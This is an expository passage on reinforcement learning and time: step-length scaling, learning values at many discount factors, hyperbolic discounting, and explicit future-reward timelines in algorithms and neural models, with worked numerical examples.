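Tallec and colleagues built this into a deep learning program, Deep Advantage Updating. One part estimates the value of the state, and another estimates the scaled effect of each action, with the effect of the preferred action fixed at zero. They also made the learning rates proportional to the step length, so that a second of experience changes the estimates by a similar amount whatever the number of steps. For exploration, they used random disturbances that persist over time, because if a robot only occasionally picks a random action for one very short step, the random actions average out and it never gets far from its usual path.

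Tallec and colleagues tested the program on simulated control tasks against standard deep Q-learning methods, which they also gave the corrected discount factor. On a pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant", the new program performed reasonably at every step length. With short steps, the standard method did worse on the ant and became more erratic on the pendulum. The results were less clear on two other tasks. Noise dominated the results on a pole-balancing task, and on a running "half-cheetah" the new program's performance still varied with the step length. They suggest that the cheetah's several distinct ways of moving, such as walking on its head, create sudden jumps in value that their theory does not allow for.

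Later work has kept the diagnosis and refined the remedy. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) ranks actions by the limiting ratio, which Jia and Zhou introduced for randomly changing environments in 2023. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) combines the state's value and the effect of the action in one number. With γ now standing for the discount per step, it uses

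(Q − V)/(1 − γ) + V

For the robot, this gives 0.729 for driving and 0 for waiting at every step length in the table, so the choice is equally clear at all of them.

Even with the right scaling, steps can be too short. *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes learning from a fixed number of recorded steps in a noisy environment. Shorter steps approximate the continuous process more closely, but the learner has to estimate rates of change, and over a very short step random noise is much larger than the actual movement. Below some step length, the added statistical error outweighs the benefit of the closer approximation.

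Step length can also be hard to choose when a task combines fast and slow processes. Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine*, trained programs to control a simulated engine in which waves of combustion race around a ring. The wave pattern can take roughly 25 times as long to change substantially as a wave takes to complete a lap. Short steps let the controller influence individual waves but put many steps between an action and its effect on the pattern, while long steps do the reverse. Holme and colleagues solved this by changing the description of the state so that the controller observed and acted in a frame that moved with the waves, where the pattern appeared almost still. Controllers trained this way learned more reliably and worked over a wider range of step lengths than those using a stationary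 frame.

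## The case for learning with many discount rates at once

Putting elapsed time in the state lets a learner act at the right moment, but each state still has a single value that combines a reward's size with its delay. Another proposal keeps the TD rule but runs many copies of it on the same experience, each with its own discount factor, so that every state has a set of values. The delay can then be worked out from how these values differ.

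Suppose a state leads to one certain reward of 10, three steps away. At γ = 0.9 its value is 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, and at γ = 0.5 it is 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25. Neither number is enough alone, but the size of the reward cancels out of the ratio:

7.29 / 1.25 = 5.832 = (0.9 / 0.5)³ = 1.8³

The exponent is the delay, which the learner can calculate as ln 5.832 / ln 1.8 = 3. It can then divide 7.29 by 0.9³ to get the size, 10.

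A second discount factor also separates futures that look identical at γ = 0.9:

| What lies ahead | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A reward of 1, two steps away | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| A reward of 0.9, one step away | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| An immediate reward of 1 with probability 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| A reward of 0.081 on every step, forever | 0.81 | 0.162 |

Learning with many discount rates does not distinguish a certain immediate reward of 0.81 from the gamble in the third row. The two have the same value at every discount factor, because values are averages and the two have the same average.

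### Value as a Laplace transform

The ratio works only if the learner knows that there is a single reward. To see what a larger set of values contains, let R(τ) be the expected reward after τ steps of delay, so that R(0) is the expected reward on the next move. The value at discount factor γ is

V(γ) = R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + γ³R(3) + …

For a fixed state, the R terms are constants, so value is a power series in γ with the expected rewards as its coefficients. TD learning with many discount factors estimates this curve at many points. The curve's height at γ = 0 is R(0), its slope there is R(1), and its higher derivatives there give the later rewards.

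The same relation has a well-known form in continuous time. With the discount rate ρ = −ln γ, the weight γ^τ equals e^(−ρτ), and the sum becomes an integral:

V(ρ) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρτ) R(τ) dτ

Value as a function of the discount rate is the *Laplace transform* of expected reward over future time. In discrete time, it is a Z-transform. Both transforms have inverses, so the values at all discount rates together determine the expected reward at every delay. Tano, Dayan and Pouget (2020) used this in *A Local Temporal Difference Code for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* to recover a timeline of rewards from ordinary TD values.

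Two discount factors may not be enough to determine the rewards if there can be more than one. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, a single reward of 10 three steps away has values of 7.29 and 1.25, but so does a pair of rewards of about 3.21 two steps away and 7.14 four steps away. A third discount factor of 0.7 gives slightly different values, 3.43 for the single reward and 3.29 for the pair. Two rewards involve four unknowns, two sizes and two delays, and four discount factors are always enough to determine them. If any of the next N moves might bring a reward, there are N unknown expected rewards, and the learner needs N discount factors to solve for them.

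### Why small errors matter

In practice, TD value estimates are never exact, because chance outcomes keep them fluctuating around the true values. Inverting the transform can turn small errors in the estimates into very large errors in the timeline.

Suppose the learner uses discount factors of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and knows that all rewards fall within the next four moves. The only reward is again 10, and it arrives after three steps, so the correct values are 2.16, 3.43, 5.12 and 7.29. The table shows the rewards the learner recovers if one of these values is too high by 0.01.

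| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True expected reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Recovered with 5.13 instead of 5.12 at γ = 0.8 | 1.89 | −7.95 | 11.00 | 5.00 |
| Recovered with discount factors 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the same error at γ = 0.7 | 0.08 | −0.54 | 1.06 | 9.38 |

In the second row, an error of 0.2% in one value produces a large reward at the wrong time and a large penalty that does not exist. This happens because the weights for neighboring delays, such as γ² and γ³, change with γ in similar ways. A false reward at one delay and a false penalty at the next almost cancel in every value, so together they barely change the values. In the third row, spreading out the discount factors helps, but the largest error in the timeline is still about 100 times the error in the value. The problem gets worse with more possible delays.

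A further difficulty is that distant rewards barely affect the values with low γ. At γ = 0.5, a reward of 10 that is ten steps away has a value of just under 0.01, so an error of 0.01 could double that value or reduce it to zero. Almost all the information about distant rewards therefore lies in the values with γ close to 1. These are also the hardest to learn, because TD updates become much more variable as γ approaches 1, as *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) notes.

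The usual remedy is *regularization*, which gives up some accuracy in return for stability. Instead of looking for rewards that reproduce the values exactly, the learner looks for the timeline that minimizes

(squared mismatch with the values) + c² × (sum of the squared rewards)

The constant c sets how strongly the method avoids large rewards that the values barely support. The timeline can be split into a set of standard patterns, each of which affects the values with its own strength σ. Plain inversion divides by σ to recover a pattern, so if σ is 0.001, an error of 0.01 in the values becomes an error of 10 in the timeline. Regularized inversion multiplies by σ/(σ² + c²) instead. With c = 0.01, the same error becomes only about 0.1, but the learner recovers only about 1% of that pattern in the true timeline. It recovers almost all of a pattern with a strength of 1.

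Tano and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with rewards of 1 after one step and after eight steps. With exact values, plain inversion recovered both perfectly. Regularization made the recovered rewards smaller and more spread out, especially the later one, because the weak patterns mostly concern the distant future. It preserves roughly when a reward will come, but not the fine detail of a distant sequence, such as whether two late rewards are one step apart or three.

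The choice of inversion method and discount factors also matters. Tano and colleagues found that an older method from neuroscience, which uses high-order derivatives of the values in a formula by Emil Post, was very sensitive to noise. They got better results from regularized inversion, especially with discount factors chosen so that 1/ln γ was evenly spaced. A spacing of two steps, for instance, gives discount factors of about 0.61, 0.78, 0.85 and 0.88, which get closer together as they approach 1.

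Regularization adds a blur that grows in proportion to the delay. Tano and colleagues regard this as realistic, because animals' timing errors also grow roughly in proportion to the interval. But the blur makes the method less precise for a program that has to press a key on exactly the fiftieth step.

### Recovering the size and probability of rewards

A learner cannot distinguish a certain reward from a gamble with the same average by using different discount factors alone. Tano and colleagues solved this by also giving the learner a set of reward thresholds. Each unit has a threshold θ and a discount factor γ. It treats any reward above θ as 1 and any other reward as 0, and otherwise learns by the ordinary TD(0) rule.

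Because the average of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, the unit's value converges to the discounted sum of the probabilities that each future reward will exceed θ. Inverting across the discount factors gives the probability for each delay separately. Subtracting the probability for one threshold from the probability for the threshold just below it gives the probability that the reward at that delay lies between the two.

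In one of their examples, the learner receives 2 or −2 with equal probability on each of the first two moves, and 1 or −1 on each of the next two. If the later rewards are also equally likely, the expected reward is zero on every move, so an ordinary TD value would be zero at every discount factor. The units with thresholds recovered a smoothed version of the correct probabilities for each of the four moves.

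The method belongs to *distributional* reinforcement learning, in which a learner estimates the whole range of possible returns instead of only their average. In an earlier distributional model of dopamine neurons, some units react more strongly to positive errors and others to negative ones. Each unit needs a random sample of the next state's return to calculate its error, and producing that sample requires combining all the units' estimates and solving an optimization problem. In the method of Tano and colleagues, each unit needs only the reward and its own two estimates. They call this a *local* code, and it makes the method more plausible for a brain. The inversion combines information from many units, but learning does not depend on it.

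A recovered timeline also lets the learner adjust to some changes without further training. In another simulation, a state led to either a near reward or a distant one, and after 1,500 trials the task became too short for the distant reward to arrive. If it knew the new length, the learner with a timeline could leave the later steps out of its sum and get the correct answer immediately. The earlier distributional method had to relearn its estimates.

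The timeline does not show how rewards at different times are related. Suppose two rewards each have a 50% chance of being 1 and otherwise are 0. The probabilities at each moment are the same whether the rewards always match, so that the total is 0 or 2, or never match, so that the total is always 1. Tano and colleagues handled this with a third group of settings, in which units add up several successive rewards before applying their thresholds. With 20 settings for each of the three properties, the method would need 8,000 units, compared with about 20 for the earlier method.

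Nor do extra discount factors replace time in the state. In the earlier example of juice on the fourth move after a tone, suppose the learner's state is "silence" throughout the wait. On three moves out of four, silence leads to more silence, and on the fourth it leads to juice. With a small learning rate, TD learning settles where the errors average to zero, which gives

V(γ) = 1/(4 − 3γ) = 1/4 + (3/16)γ + (9/64)γ² + …

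The coefficients give the recovered timeline, with a 25% chance of juice on the next move, 19% on the one after, 14% on the third, and so on. The learner would recover the same timeline if juice came at random with a 25% chance on every move. More discount factors would make this timeline more precise, but it would still be wrong. If the state does track the time since the tone, the learner can use the extra values to work out how long remains until the juice.

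### Hyperbolic discounting as an average

Interest in multiple time scales began with the aim of letting a program plan in large and small steps together. *TD Models* (Sutton, 1995) used TD learning to predict future states as well as rewards, at several time scales in one structure. A lecture summary by Koranne (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (2 of 4)*, describes a "blurred" version in which the predicted states are only approximately n steps ahead. In one small test, a program following a wall predicted whether it would collide with the wall, lose contact with it or reach the exit. Sutton's work dealt only with prediction under fixed behavior and did not use the mixture of time scales to change how reward loses value with delay.

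That use came from psychology. People, monkeys, rats and pigeons often appear to discount delayed rewards *hyperbolically*, so that a reward after a delay of t is worth

1/(1 + kt)

of its immediate value, where k sets how steep the discounting is. With k = 1 and time in days, a reward keeps 1/2 of its value after one day, 1/3 after two and 1/4 after three. The loss from each additional day keeps getting smaller, whereas exponential discounting removes the same fraction every day.

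Hyperbolic discounting can produce *preference reversals*. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, give the example of a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money today, but many would wait the extra day if the choice were between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366 days. With k = 1, tomorrow's $1.1 million is worth 1.1/2 = $0.55 million now, less than the $1 million available today. A year away, the larger sum is worth more, at 1.1/367 compared with 1/366. An exponential discounter makes the same choice in both cases because it always compares 1 with 1.1γ.

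TD learning cannot use hyperbolic weights directly. The Bellman equation depends on factoring a constant γ out of the weights on all rewards after the first. Dropping the first of the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... leaves 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., which is not a constant multiple of the original series. The learner therefore can't get the sum it needs from the value of the next state.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, found a way around this. Their simulated animal consists of many "micro-agents", each of which runs TD learning with its own exponential discount factor, drawn at random from between 0 and 1. The animal chooses actions by combining their estimates. If the discount factors are spread evenly, the average weight on a reward t steps away is

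∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = [γ^(t+1)/(t + 1)]₀¹ = 1/(1 + t)

which is hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. The reason is that values with a low γ contribute to the average only for near rewards. As the delay grows, the patient values with γ close to 1 make up more and more of what remains, so each further step costs less.

A finite set of discount factors approximates hyperbolic discounting. Ten evenly spaced factors from 0.05 to 0.95 give an average weight of 0.087 at ten steps, close to the hyperbolic weight of 0.091. At 100 steps, only the largest factor still contributes noticeably, and the average is 0.0006, well below the hyperbolic weight of 0.0099.

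Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested their model on a standard animal experiment, in which the subject chooses between two levers that give different rewards after different delays. The experimenter adjusts one delay until the subject chooses both levers equally often, and then repeats this for other values of the fixed delay. If the second reward is twice the first, hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 predicts equal choice when

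second delay = 2 × first delay + 1

Under exponential discounting, the two delays would always differ by the same amount, so the slope would be 1 instead of 2. The simulated animal's choices followed the hyperbolic pattern, with a slope equal to the ratio of the rewards.

The micro-agents had to keep separate values. When Kurth-Nelson and Redish gave them a shared value table, each move in a chain of states multiplied the value by the average discount factor, 1/2. A reward ten moves away then kept only about 0.1% of its value instead of 9%, and the discounting was exponential again. With more high discount factors in the mixture, the simulated animal became more patient, and with more low ones it became more impulsive. Kurth-Nelson and Redish suggest that differences in the mixture may explain why smokers, problem gamblers and drug users discount faster than other people. Some recent recordings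 cited in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) suggest that dopamine neurons vary in their discount rates.

A single learner can also produce hyperbolic behavior. One model modifies the TD rule so that the size of the value indicates the delay, with a lower value making the reward seem further away. A second reward nearby raises the value and so makes the first seem closer. This model therefore predicts that a series of rewards is worth more than the sum of the rewards' separate values, whereas in the micro-agent model it is worth that sum.

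*Discounting of reward sequences* (Zarr, Alexander and Brown, 2014) tested the difference by asking 25 people to choose between an immediate sum and later payments, such as $1,000 after 6, 18 and 30 months. Models that added up separately discounted rewards generally fitted the choices better. The money was hypothetical and the answers were noisy. Zarr and colleagues used a plain hyperbolic formula in place of the micro-agents, so the result is evidence against the single-learner model but doesn't show that people average many exponential values.

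Averaging the values also loses information about when rewards will come, because the average is one number per state that mixes size with delay, just as a single exponential value does. A learner that uses the average to make hyperbolic choices must also keep the separate values to forecast the timing of rewards.

### Discounting under unknown risk

A single discount factor suits a world that has a known 1 − γ chance of ending after each step. Fedus and colleagues build on an argument by Peter Sozou about what happens when this risk, the *hazard rate*, is unknown. If every per-step chance of survival between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance of surviving t steps is the same integral as before, 1/(1 + t). The longer the world has already lasted, the more likely it is to be a safe one, so the danger of each further step appears smaller. Other beliefs about the risk give other discount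 curves, which a learner can produce by giving unequal weights to its exponential values. For hyperbolic discounting with any k, the weight is

w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1)

Fedus and colleagues first tested this in a simple environment called Pathworld. The agent chooses one of several paths, where path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. On each trial, the environment draws a hidden per-step risk of dying from a distribution that corresponds to k = 0.05. Under the hyperbolic formula, a path of 100 steps to a reward of 10 is worth 10/(1 + 0.05 × 100), or about 1.67. With a discount factor of 0.975, which they tuned so that the agent would pick the right path, the same path is worth only about 0.80.

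The weighted sum of exponential values estimated the true values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor. In that test, the agent's assumed distribution of risks matched the environment's exactly, and most of the advantage came from this match. When the risks instead came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the errors were 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

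### Atari games and the value of extra predictions

Fedus and colleagues then applied the method to Atari video games. They started with Rainbow, a strong deep Q-learning program, and changed its neural network to estimate action values for many discount factors at once. The estimates shared one internal description of the screen, and each discount factor had its own small output. The new program, Hyper-Rainbow, combined these estimates into hyperbolic values and used them to choose its actions. It outperformed Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three training runs per game.

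A second program, Multi-Rainbow, learned the same set of values but chose its actions using a single, ordinary discount factor, and it did nearly as well. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from learning the extra values rather than from using hyperbolic discounting to choose actions.

Researchers call such extra predictions *auxiliary tasks*. Rewards in many games are rare, so a network that predicts only one value learns little about which features of the screen matter. Predicting values over short and long horizons forces the shared part of the network to represent both what is about to happen and what will matter later. Fedus and colleagues were not surprised that hyperbolic choices added so little, since Atari games have few of the unknown risks that would make such choices useful. They did not try to recover the timing of rewards from the values, so the experiment provides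 little evidence about whether a timeline would help.

The benefit also depended on the rest of the program. When Fedus and colleagues added the extra predictions to C51, a simpler program that learns the distribution of returns, C51 did better on nine of ten games. The predictions did not combine well with Rainbow's *prioritized replay*, which makes the program train more often on past experiences with large TD errors, and Rainbow did worse on four of the ten games. Rainbow had set these priorities by averaging the errors across all discount factors. In preliminary tests, it worked better to use only the error for the largest discount factor, which also guided the program's actions.

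Later work has extended the approach. *Efficient Multi-Horizon Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* combines several horizons with a deeper network and tests choosing actions with both exponential and hyperbolic discounting on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. Samiei and colleagues replace the fixed weights of Fedus and colleagues with weights that the agent learns for each state.

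Moghimi and colleagues identify a flaw in how Hyper-Rainbow acts. A hyperbolic agent that plans on day 0 to pass up $1 million on day 365 for $1.1 million on day 366 will switch to the $1 million on day 365, because it is then immediate. To maximize the hyperbolic return measured from day 0, the agent should keep to its plan, so its policy has to depend on how much time has passed. Hyper-Rainbow instead applies the same weights at every step, as if each were day 0. Schultheis and colleagues had already pointed out in 2022 that policies need to be time-dependent.

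The integral shows what the correction involves. For a reward that is τ steps away when t steps have already passed, the weight measured from the start is

1/(1 + t + τ) = ∫₀¹ γ^t γ^τ dγ

so the agent should multiply the weight on each value by γ^t. After nine steps, this factor is 0.39 for γ = 0.9 but only 0.002 for γ = 0.5. The patient values gradually take over, and the agent no longer gives in to the immediate reward. Moghimi and colleagues found that a version with time-dependent choices learned faster and reached higher returns than the method of Fedus and colleagues in a simple environment, and it also did better on Atari games. To act consistently, such an agent needs many discount factors and a record of elapsed time.

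## The case for an explicit timeline of future events

Values at many discount rates encode the timing of rewards only indirectly, and small errors in those values can make the timing impossible to recover accurately. Some researchers would instead have the learner represent the future directly, as a *future timeline* of the events or rewards expected at each delay. When a decision requires a value, the learner can then compute a weighted sum over the timeline, using weights that suit that decision.

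*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points, or down along a row of four coins worth 1 point each. At γ = 0.95, the two routes have similar values, 3.26 for the chest and 3.52 for the coins, but very different reward timelines: 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 for the chest and 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 for the coins.

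A value can also combine good and bad outcomes that come at different times. *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time* (Tiganj, Gershman and colleagues, 2018) describes a cup of coffee that will burn the buyer's mouth now but taste delicious in a few minutes. Whether to buy it depends on how long the buyer can wait, but an average of the burn and the pleasure does not take that into account. A TD learner could handle this by including elapsed time in its state, but the number of states grows quickly if it has to time several stimuli at once. Ten time bins for each of five stimuli give 10⁵ (100,000) combinations.

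### One discount factor at two time scales

Tiganj and colleagues also object that a discount factor ties the learner to one time scale. At γ = 0.9, an agent prefers $1.20 after two steps, which is worth 1.2 × 0.81 = 0.97, to $1 after one step, which is worth 0.90. If both delays are 100 times longer, the agent prefers $1 after 100 steps, which is worth about 0.000027, to $30,000 after 200 steps, which is worth about 0.000021. The later reward would have to exceed about $37,600 for the agent to choose it.

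The agent is correctly maximizing the return it was given, but its designer has to choose γ before knowing which delays will matter. In another example from Tiganj and colleagues, an agent living in Boston would have to learn that paying for coffee brings a cup in about a minute and that changing to the Red Line leads to Harvard Square in about 20 minutes.

Discounting by a power law such as 1/delay removes the problem. To be preferred, the later reward then has to be more than twice as large as the earlier one, whether the delays are 1 and 2 steps or 100 and 200. But as Tiganj and colleagues acknowledge, a learner can also approximate power-law discounting by combining values computed with many discount factors. The example is therefore an argument against using a single γ, and the case for a timeline has to rest on what a learner can do when it knows the delays.

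### A compressed record of the past

Tiganj and colleagues build their future timeline out of a record of the past. The record starts with *leaky integrators*, units whose activity jumps when an event occurs and then decays. Each type of event has its own set of units, and each unit in the set has its own decay rate ρ. If f(t) is a brief pulse when the event occurs and zero at other times, the unit's activity F changes at the rate

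dF/dt = −ρF + f(t)

After a single event, the activity is e^(−ρt), where t is the time since the event. Five seconds after a tone, a unit with a decay rate of 1 per second has an activity of 0.007, while a unit with a rate of 0.1 per second is still at 0.61. For any history of events, the activities of the whole set are

F(ρ) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρτ) f(t − τ) dτ

This is the Laplace transform of the past. It has the same form as the relation between discounted values and future rewards, except that τ now measures how long ago something happened.

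A second layer of units approximately inverts the transform, using the formula by Emil Post that Tano and colleagues found so sensitive to noise. It compares the activities of integrators with similar decay rates by taking the kth derivative of F with respect to ρ:

f̃(τ) = Cρ^(k+1) × (kth derivative of F), where τ = k/ρ

Here k is a whole number that sets the sharpness of the record, and C depends only on k. If the event happened once, t seconds ago, the result is

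f̃(τ) = C(1/τ)(t/τ)^k e^(−kt/τ)

As t grows, the power of t/τ rises and the exponential falls, and their product is greatest at t = τ. The unit for τ = 10 seconds is therefore most active ten seconds after the event. As more time passes, activity moves along the row to units with larger τ.

The peaks get broader with delay. Goh, Ursekar and Howard (2021), in *Predicting the future with a scale-invariant temporal memory for the past*, use k = 8, which gives a unit's activity over time a standard deviation of 0.375τ, or 3.75 seconds for the ten-second unit and 37.5 seconds for the 100-second unit. The relative precision is the same for both because, apart from the overall factor of 1/τ, the activity depends only on the ratio t/τ. This makes the mechanism *timescale invariant*. If every interval becomes four times as long, units tuned to delays four times as long respond in exactly the same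 pattern.

Because the record blurs distant delays, it needs fewer units for them. Tiganj and colleagues space the units evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each unit's τ is a fixed percentage longer than the previous one's. With 10% spacing, 74 units cover delays from 1 second to 1,000 seconds, and another 24 extend the range to 10,000 seconds. A complete serial compound with 0.1-second steps would need 10,000 units for the first range and 100,000 for the second. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Time-Scale Invariant Memory*, by Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj, applies this kind of memory to deep reinforcement learning.

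Some neurons behave much like the second layer. *Time cells* in the hippocampus, prefrontal cortex and striatum fire one after another during a delay, and those that fire later are fewer and stay active longer. The match is imperfect because the sequences in the striatum stretch when the delay is longer, while each unit in the model has a fixed τ.

### Reading the future from the past

The next step is to associate the record with whatever is happening now. When an event β occurs, the learner strengthens the connections to β from all the units that are active at that moment. For an earlier event α,

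increase in M(τ, α → β) = learning rate × f̃(τ) for α

Suppose the Boston agent changes to the Red Line and reaches Harvard Square 20 minutes later. On arrival, the units that represent "changed to the Red Line about 20 minutes ago" are active, so their connections to Harvard Square grow. The next time the agent boards the train, it reads out the same connections as a prediction:

p(τ) = M(τ, α → β)

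An association that recorded how long ago α happened now gives the time until β. Goh and colleagues divide M by the number of times α has occurred, so p(τ) is a blurred estimate of how often β follows α after a delay of τ.

This lookup gives the predictions for all delays at once, whereas a model that predicts one step at a time needs n operations to look n steps ahead. A single pairing of two events 17.4 seconds apart is also enough to connect them, without a chain of states to fill the gap.

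In exchange for an explicit timeline, the learner gives up bootstrapping and the data efficiency it provides. In Cheikhi and Russo's web shop example, a timeline learned by directly associating a design with a sale would use data only from visitors who had seen that design, not from everyone who reached the checkout. Tiganj and colleagues acknowledge that their method has to sample every branch of the future, which may be much slower than TD learning when the Markov property holds.

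An experiment by Singh and Howard, described by Tiganj and colleagues, suggests that people can search a compressed timeline. Participants learned a sequence of letters and then judged which of two letters would appear sooner. When they answered correctly, their response time depended on how soon the earlier letter was due, not the later one. When they answered wrongly, it depended on how soon the later letter was due, as if they had missed the earlier one and kept searching. Response times also grew more slowly than the delay, which fits a timeline that compresses the distant future. The experiment shows how people search an ordered sequence, but it does not test whether they built that sequence from leaky integrators.

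### Computing a value when one is needed

To turn the timeline into a value, the learner can multiply each prediction by the size of the reward and add up the results across units. Because of the logarithmic spacing, the number of units per second of delay falls as 1/τ. For a single reward r, the sum is therefore approximately proportional to

V = r ∫₀^∞ p(τ)(1/τ) dτ

If the reward always comes D seconds after the cue, p(τ) is the earlier expression for f̃(τ) with D in place of t. Substituting u = D/τ gives

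V = (r/D) × C ∫₀^∞ u^k e^(−ku) du

The integral does not depend on D, so the value is proportional to r/D. This power-law discounting follows from the spacing of the units and does not require choosing a discount factor.

The designer still has to choose the shortest and longest delays, and the invariance breaks down near both. The longest delay also matters in tasks that never end, because the sum of the weights 1/τ grows without limit as that delay increases. A steady stream of rewards therefore has a finite value only because the row of units ends at some delay. Like hyperbolic discounting, power-law discounting also leads to preference reversals.

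The learner doesn't have to use these weights. Tiganj and colleagues add a window w(τ) that specifies which delays count for the decision at hand:

V = r ∫₀^∞ p(τ)w(τ)(1/τ) dτ

They illustrate this with someone choosing lunch before a train leaves. Suppose a sandwich worth 2 takes 5 minutes and a hot meal worth 20 takes 40 minutes. With an hour to spare, the meal is better, because dividing worth by delay gives 20/40 = 0.5 for the meal and 2/5 = 0.4 for the sandwich. If the train leaves in 15 minutes, almost all of the meal's value falls after the departure, so the sandwich wins without the traveler having to learn anything new about either option.

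Researchers at Indiana University are developing agents that use a reward timeline in this way. The timeline represents the near future in more detail than the distant future, and the agent can re-evaluate it when the deadline changes without relearning the task. The university's project description includes videos of a game next to the predicted rewards, but no scores, so it doesn't show how well the agents adapt.

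Re-evaluation is also limited because a timeline learned from experience depends on the policy that produced the experience. Suppose an agent can enter a room with two paths. One leads to a reward of 1 after two moves and the other to a reward of 10 after eight moves, and either reward ends the trial. An agent that always takes the long path learns a timeline for the room with a single reward of 10, eight moves away. If the deadline then drops to five moves, the timeline shows no reward within the deadline, and the agent may avoid the room even though it could collect the reward of 1 there.

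### Associations without the blur

In the mechanism of Tiganj and colleagues, the approximate inverse blurs the record before the learner stores anything. Howard, Esfahani and colleagues (2023), in *Learning temporal relationships between symbols with Laplace Neural Manifolds*, avoid this by using the leaky integrators themselves for the associations. When β occurs τ seconds after α, the integrator for α with decay rate ρ has an activity of e^(−ρτ), and the connection at that decay rate moves a little way towards this number. After many trials,

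M(ρ) = P(β follows α) × E[e^(−ρτ)]

Suppose juice follows a tone on 80% of trials, after two seconds on half of those and four seconds on the other half. Then

M(ρ) = 0.8 × (e^(−2ρ) + e^(−4ρ))/2

At ρ = 0, this is 0.8, the probability of juice. The slope at ρ = 0 is −2.4, and dividing by −0.8 gives the average delay of three seconds. Higher derivatives give the spread and shape of the distribution, so in principle the connections contain complete information about when the juice tends to come. But reading out the full distribution requires inverting a Laplace transform, and Howard and colleagues consider Post's formula for doing this unrealistic for neurons.

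M(ρ) is closely related to the *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For each state, the successor representation gives the expected discounted number of future visits to every other state. M(ρ) gives a similar quantity for a range of discount factors γ = e^(−ρ) at once, and the learner gets it without TD errors. In TD terms, the leaky integrators are eligibility traces with many decay rates.

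Howard and colleagues extend the idea from seconds to trials. Each connection loses a little of its strength every time the cue occurs, at a rate that varies between connections. Connections that decay quickly reflect only the last few trials, while slower ones average over hundreds. By comparing them, the learner could tell whether juice has recently stopped following the tone, which a single long-run average would not reveal.

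### Predictions of approaching events

A learner that predicts juice in ten seconds should, after four seconds of waiting, predict it in six. For the past, the leaky integrators make the corresponding adjustment by themselves, since decay is all they need to do. The future has to run the other way. If the juice is due T seconds after the tone, the activity t seconds after the tone should be

e^(−ρ(T − t))

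which grows exponentially until the juice arrives.

Exponential growth also magnifies errors. In a unit with a rate of 1 per second, the activity for juice ten seconds away should start at about 0.000045 and rise to 1. An initial error of 0.001 would grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and end at 22. In a unit representing the past, the same error would shrink by that factor. A program could avoid the problem by storing the predicted delays and subtracting the elapsed time, but neurons are noisy. In *Continuous Attractor Networks for Laplace Neural Manifolds*, Daniels and Howard (2024) therefore look for a circuit that produces the growth without each unit amplifying its own errors.

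Their solution depends on the logarithmic spacing of the decay rates. If the units are arranged in a row by decay rate, then for an event τ seconds away, units with rates far below 1/τ are almost fully active, and units with rates far above it are almost silent. Activity changes smoothly between the two groups, forming an edge. When τ changes, the edge moves along the row but keeps its shape. With neighboring rates 10% apart, it moves about one unit as the delay falls from ten seconds to nine, and about seven units as it falls from two seconds to one.

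The circuit only has to hold an edge and move it along a row of units. Neighboring units push each other toward the same state, while inputs hold one end of the row on and the other off, so the edge is stable wherever it lies. If noise disturbs one unit, its neighbors restore it. Networks with a continuous range of stable states like this are called *continuous attractor networks*. A second row of units detects the edge and forms a bump of activity at the same place. Its feedback to the first row moves the edge at a speed proportional to 1/τ. The bump also serves as the approximate inverse transform, so the circuit doesn't need Post's formula.

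The basic circuit can represent only one time for each type of event. If juice may come after either two or four seconds, the circuit cannot represent both possibilities. Daniels and Howard suggest that the brain might draw one delay at random from the learned distribution. The connections would then store the whole distribution, but the timeline the animal consults at any moment would contain only one delay.

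The model also needs a rule for when a predicted event is due, because otherwise the activity would keep growing. Howard and colleagues reset the units when the fastest one becomes active. If the event has not occurred by then, the network registers its absence as an event that can be associated with other events.

Recordings from rodents reproducing an interval they had just experienced give the theory some support. In the medial prefrontal cortex, some neurons' activity decayed from the start of the reproduced interval and others' ramped up towards the planned movement, with a wide range of rates in both groups. But many of the ramping neurons ramped more slowly when the interval was longer, whereas in the model each neuron has a fixed rate. There is less evidence for neurons that fire in sequence as a predicted event approaches, and no one has clearly identified them in the hippocampus.

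### Learning a timeline with TD

TD learning can produce a timeline too, if the learner keeps a separate value for each horizon. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, develop this method. Let Vₕ(s) be the expected discounted reward over the next h moves only. The update is

Vₕ(s) ← Vₕ(s) + α[r + γVₕ₋₁(s′) − Vₕ(s)]

with V₀ = 0 everywhere. It is the TD(0) rule, except that each value bootstraps from the next shorter horizon. After a move, only h − 1 of the h moves are left.

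In the chain from A to B to C, V₃ changes from trial to trial exactly as the TD(0) estimates did, so the effect of the reward still moves back one state per trial. V₁ for B stays at 0 because the reward is two moves away, beyond V₁'s horizon.

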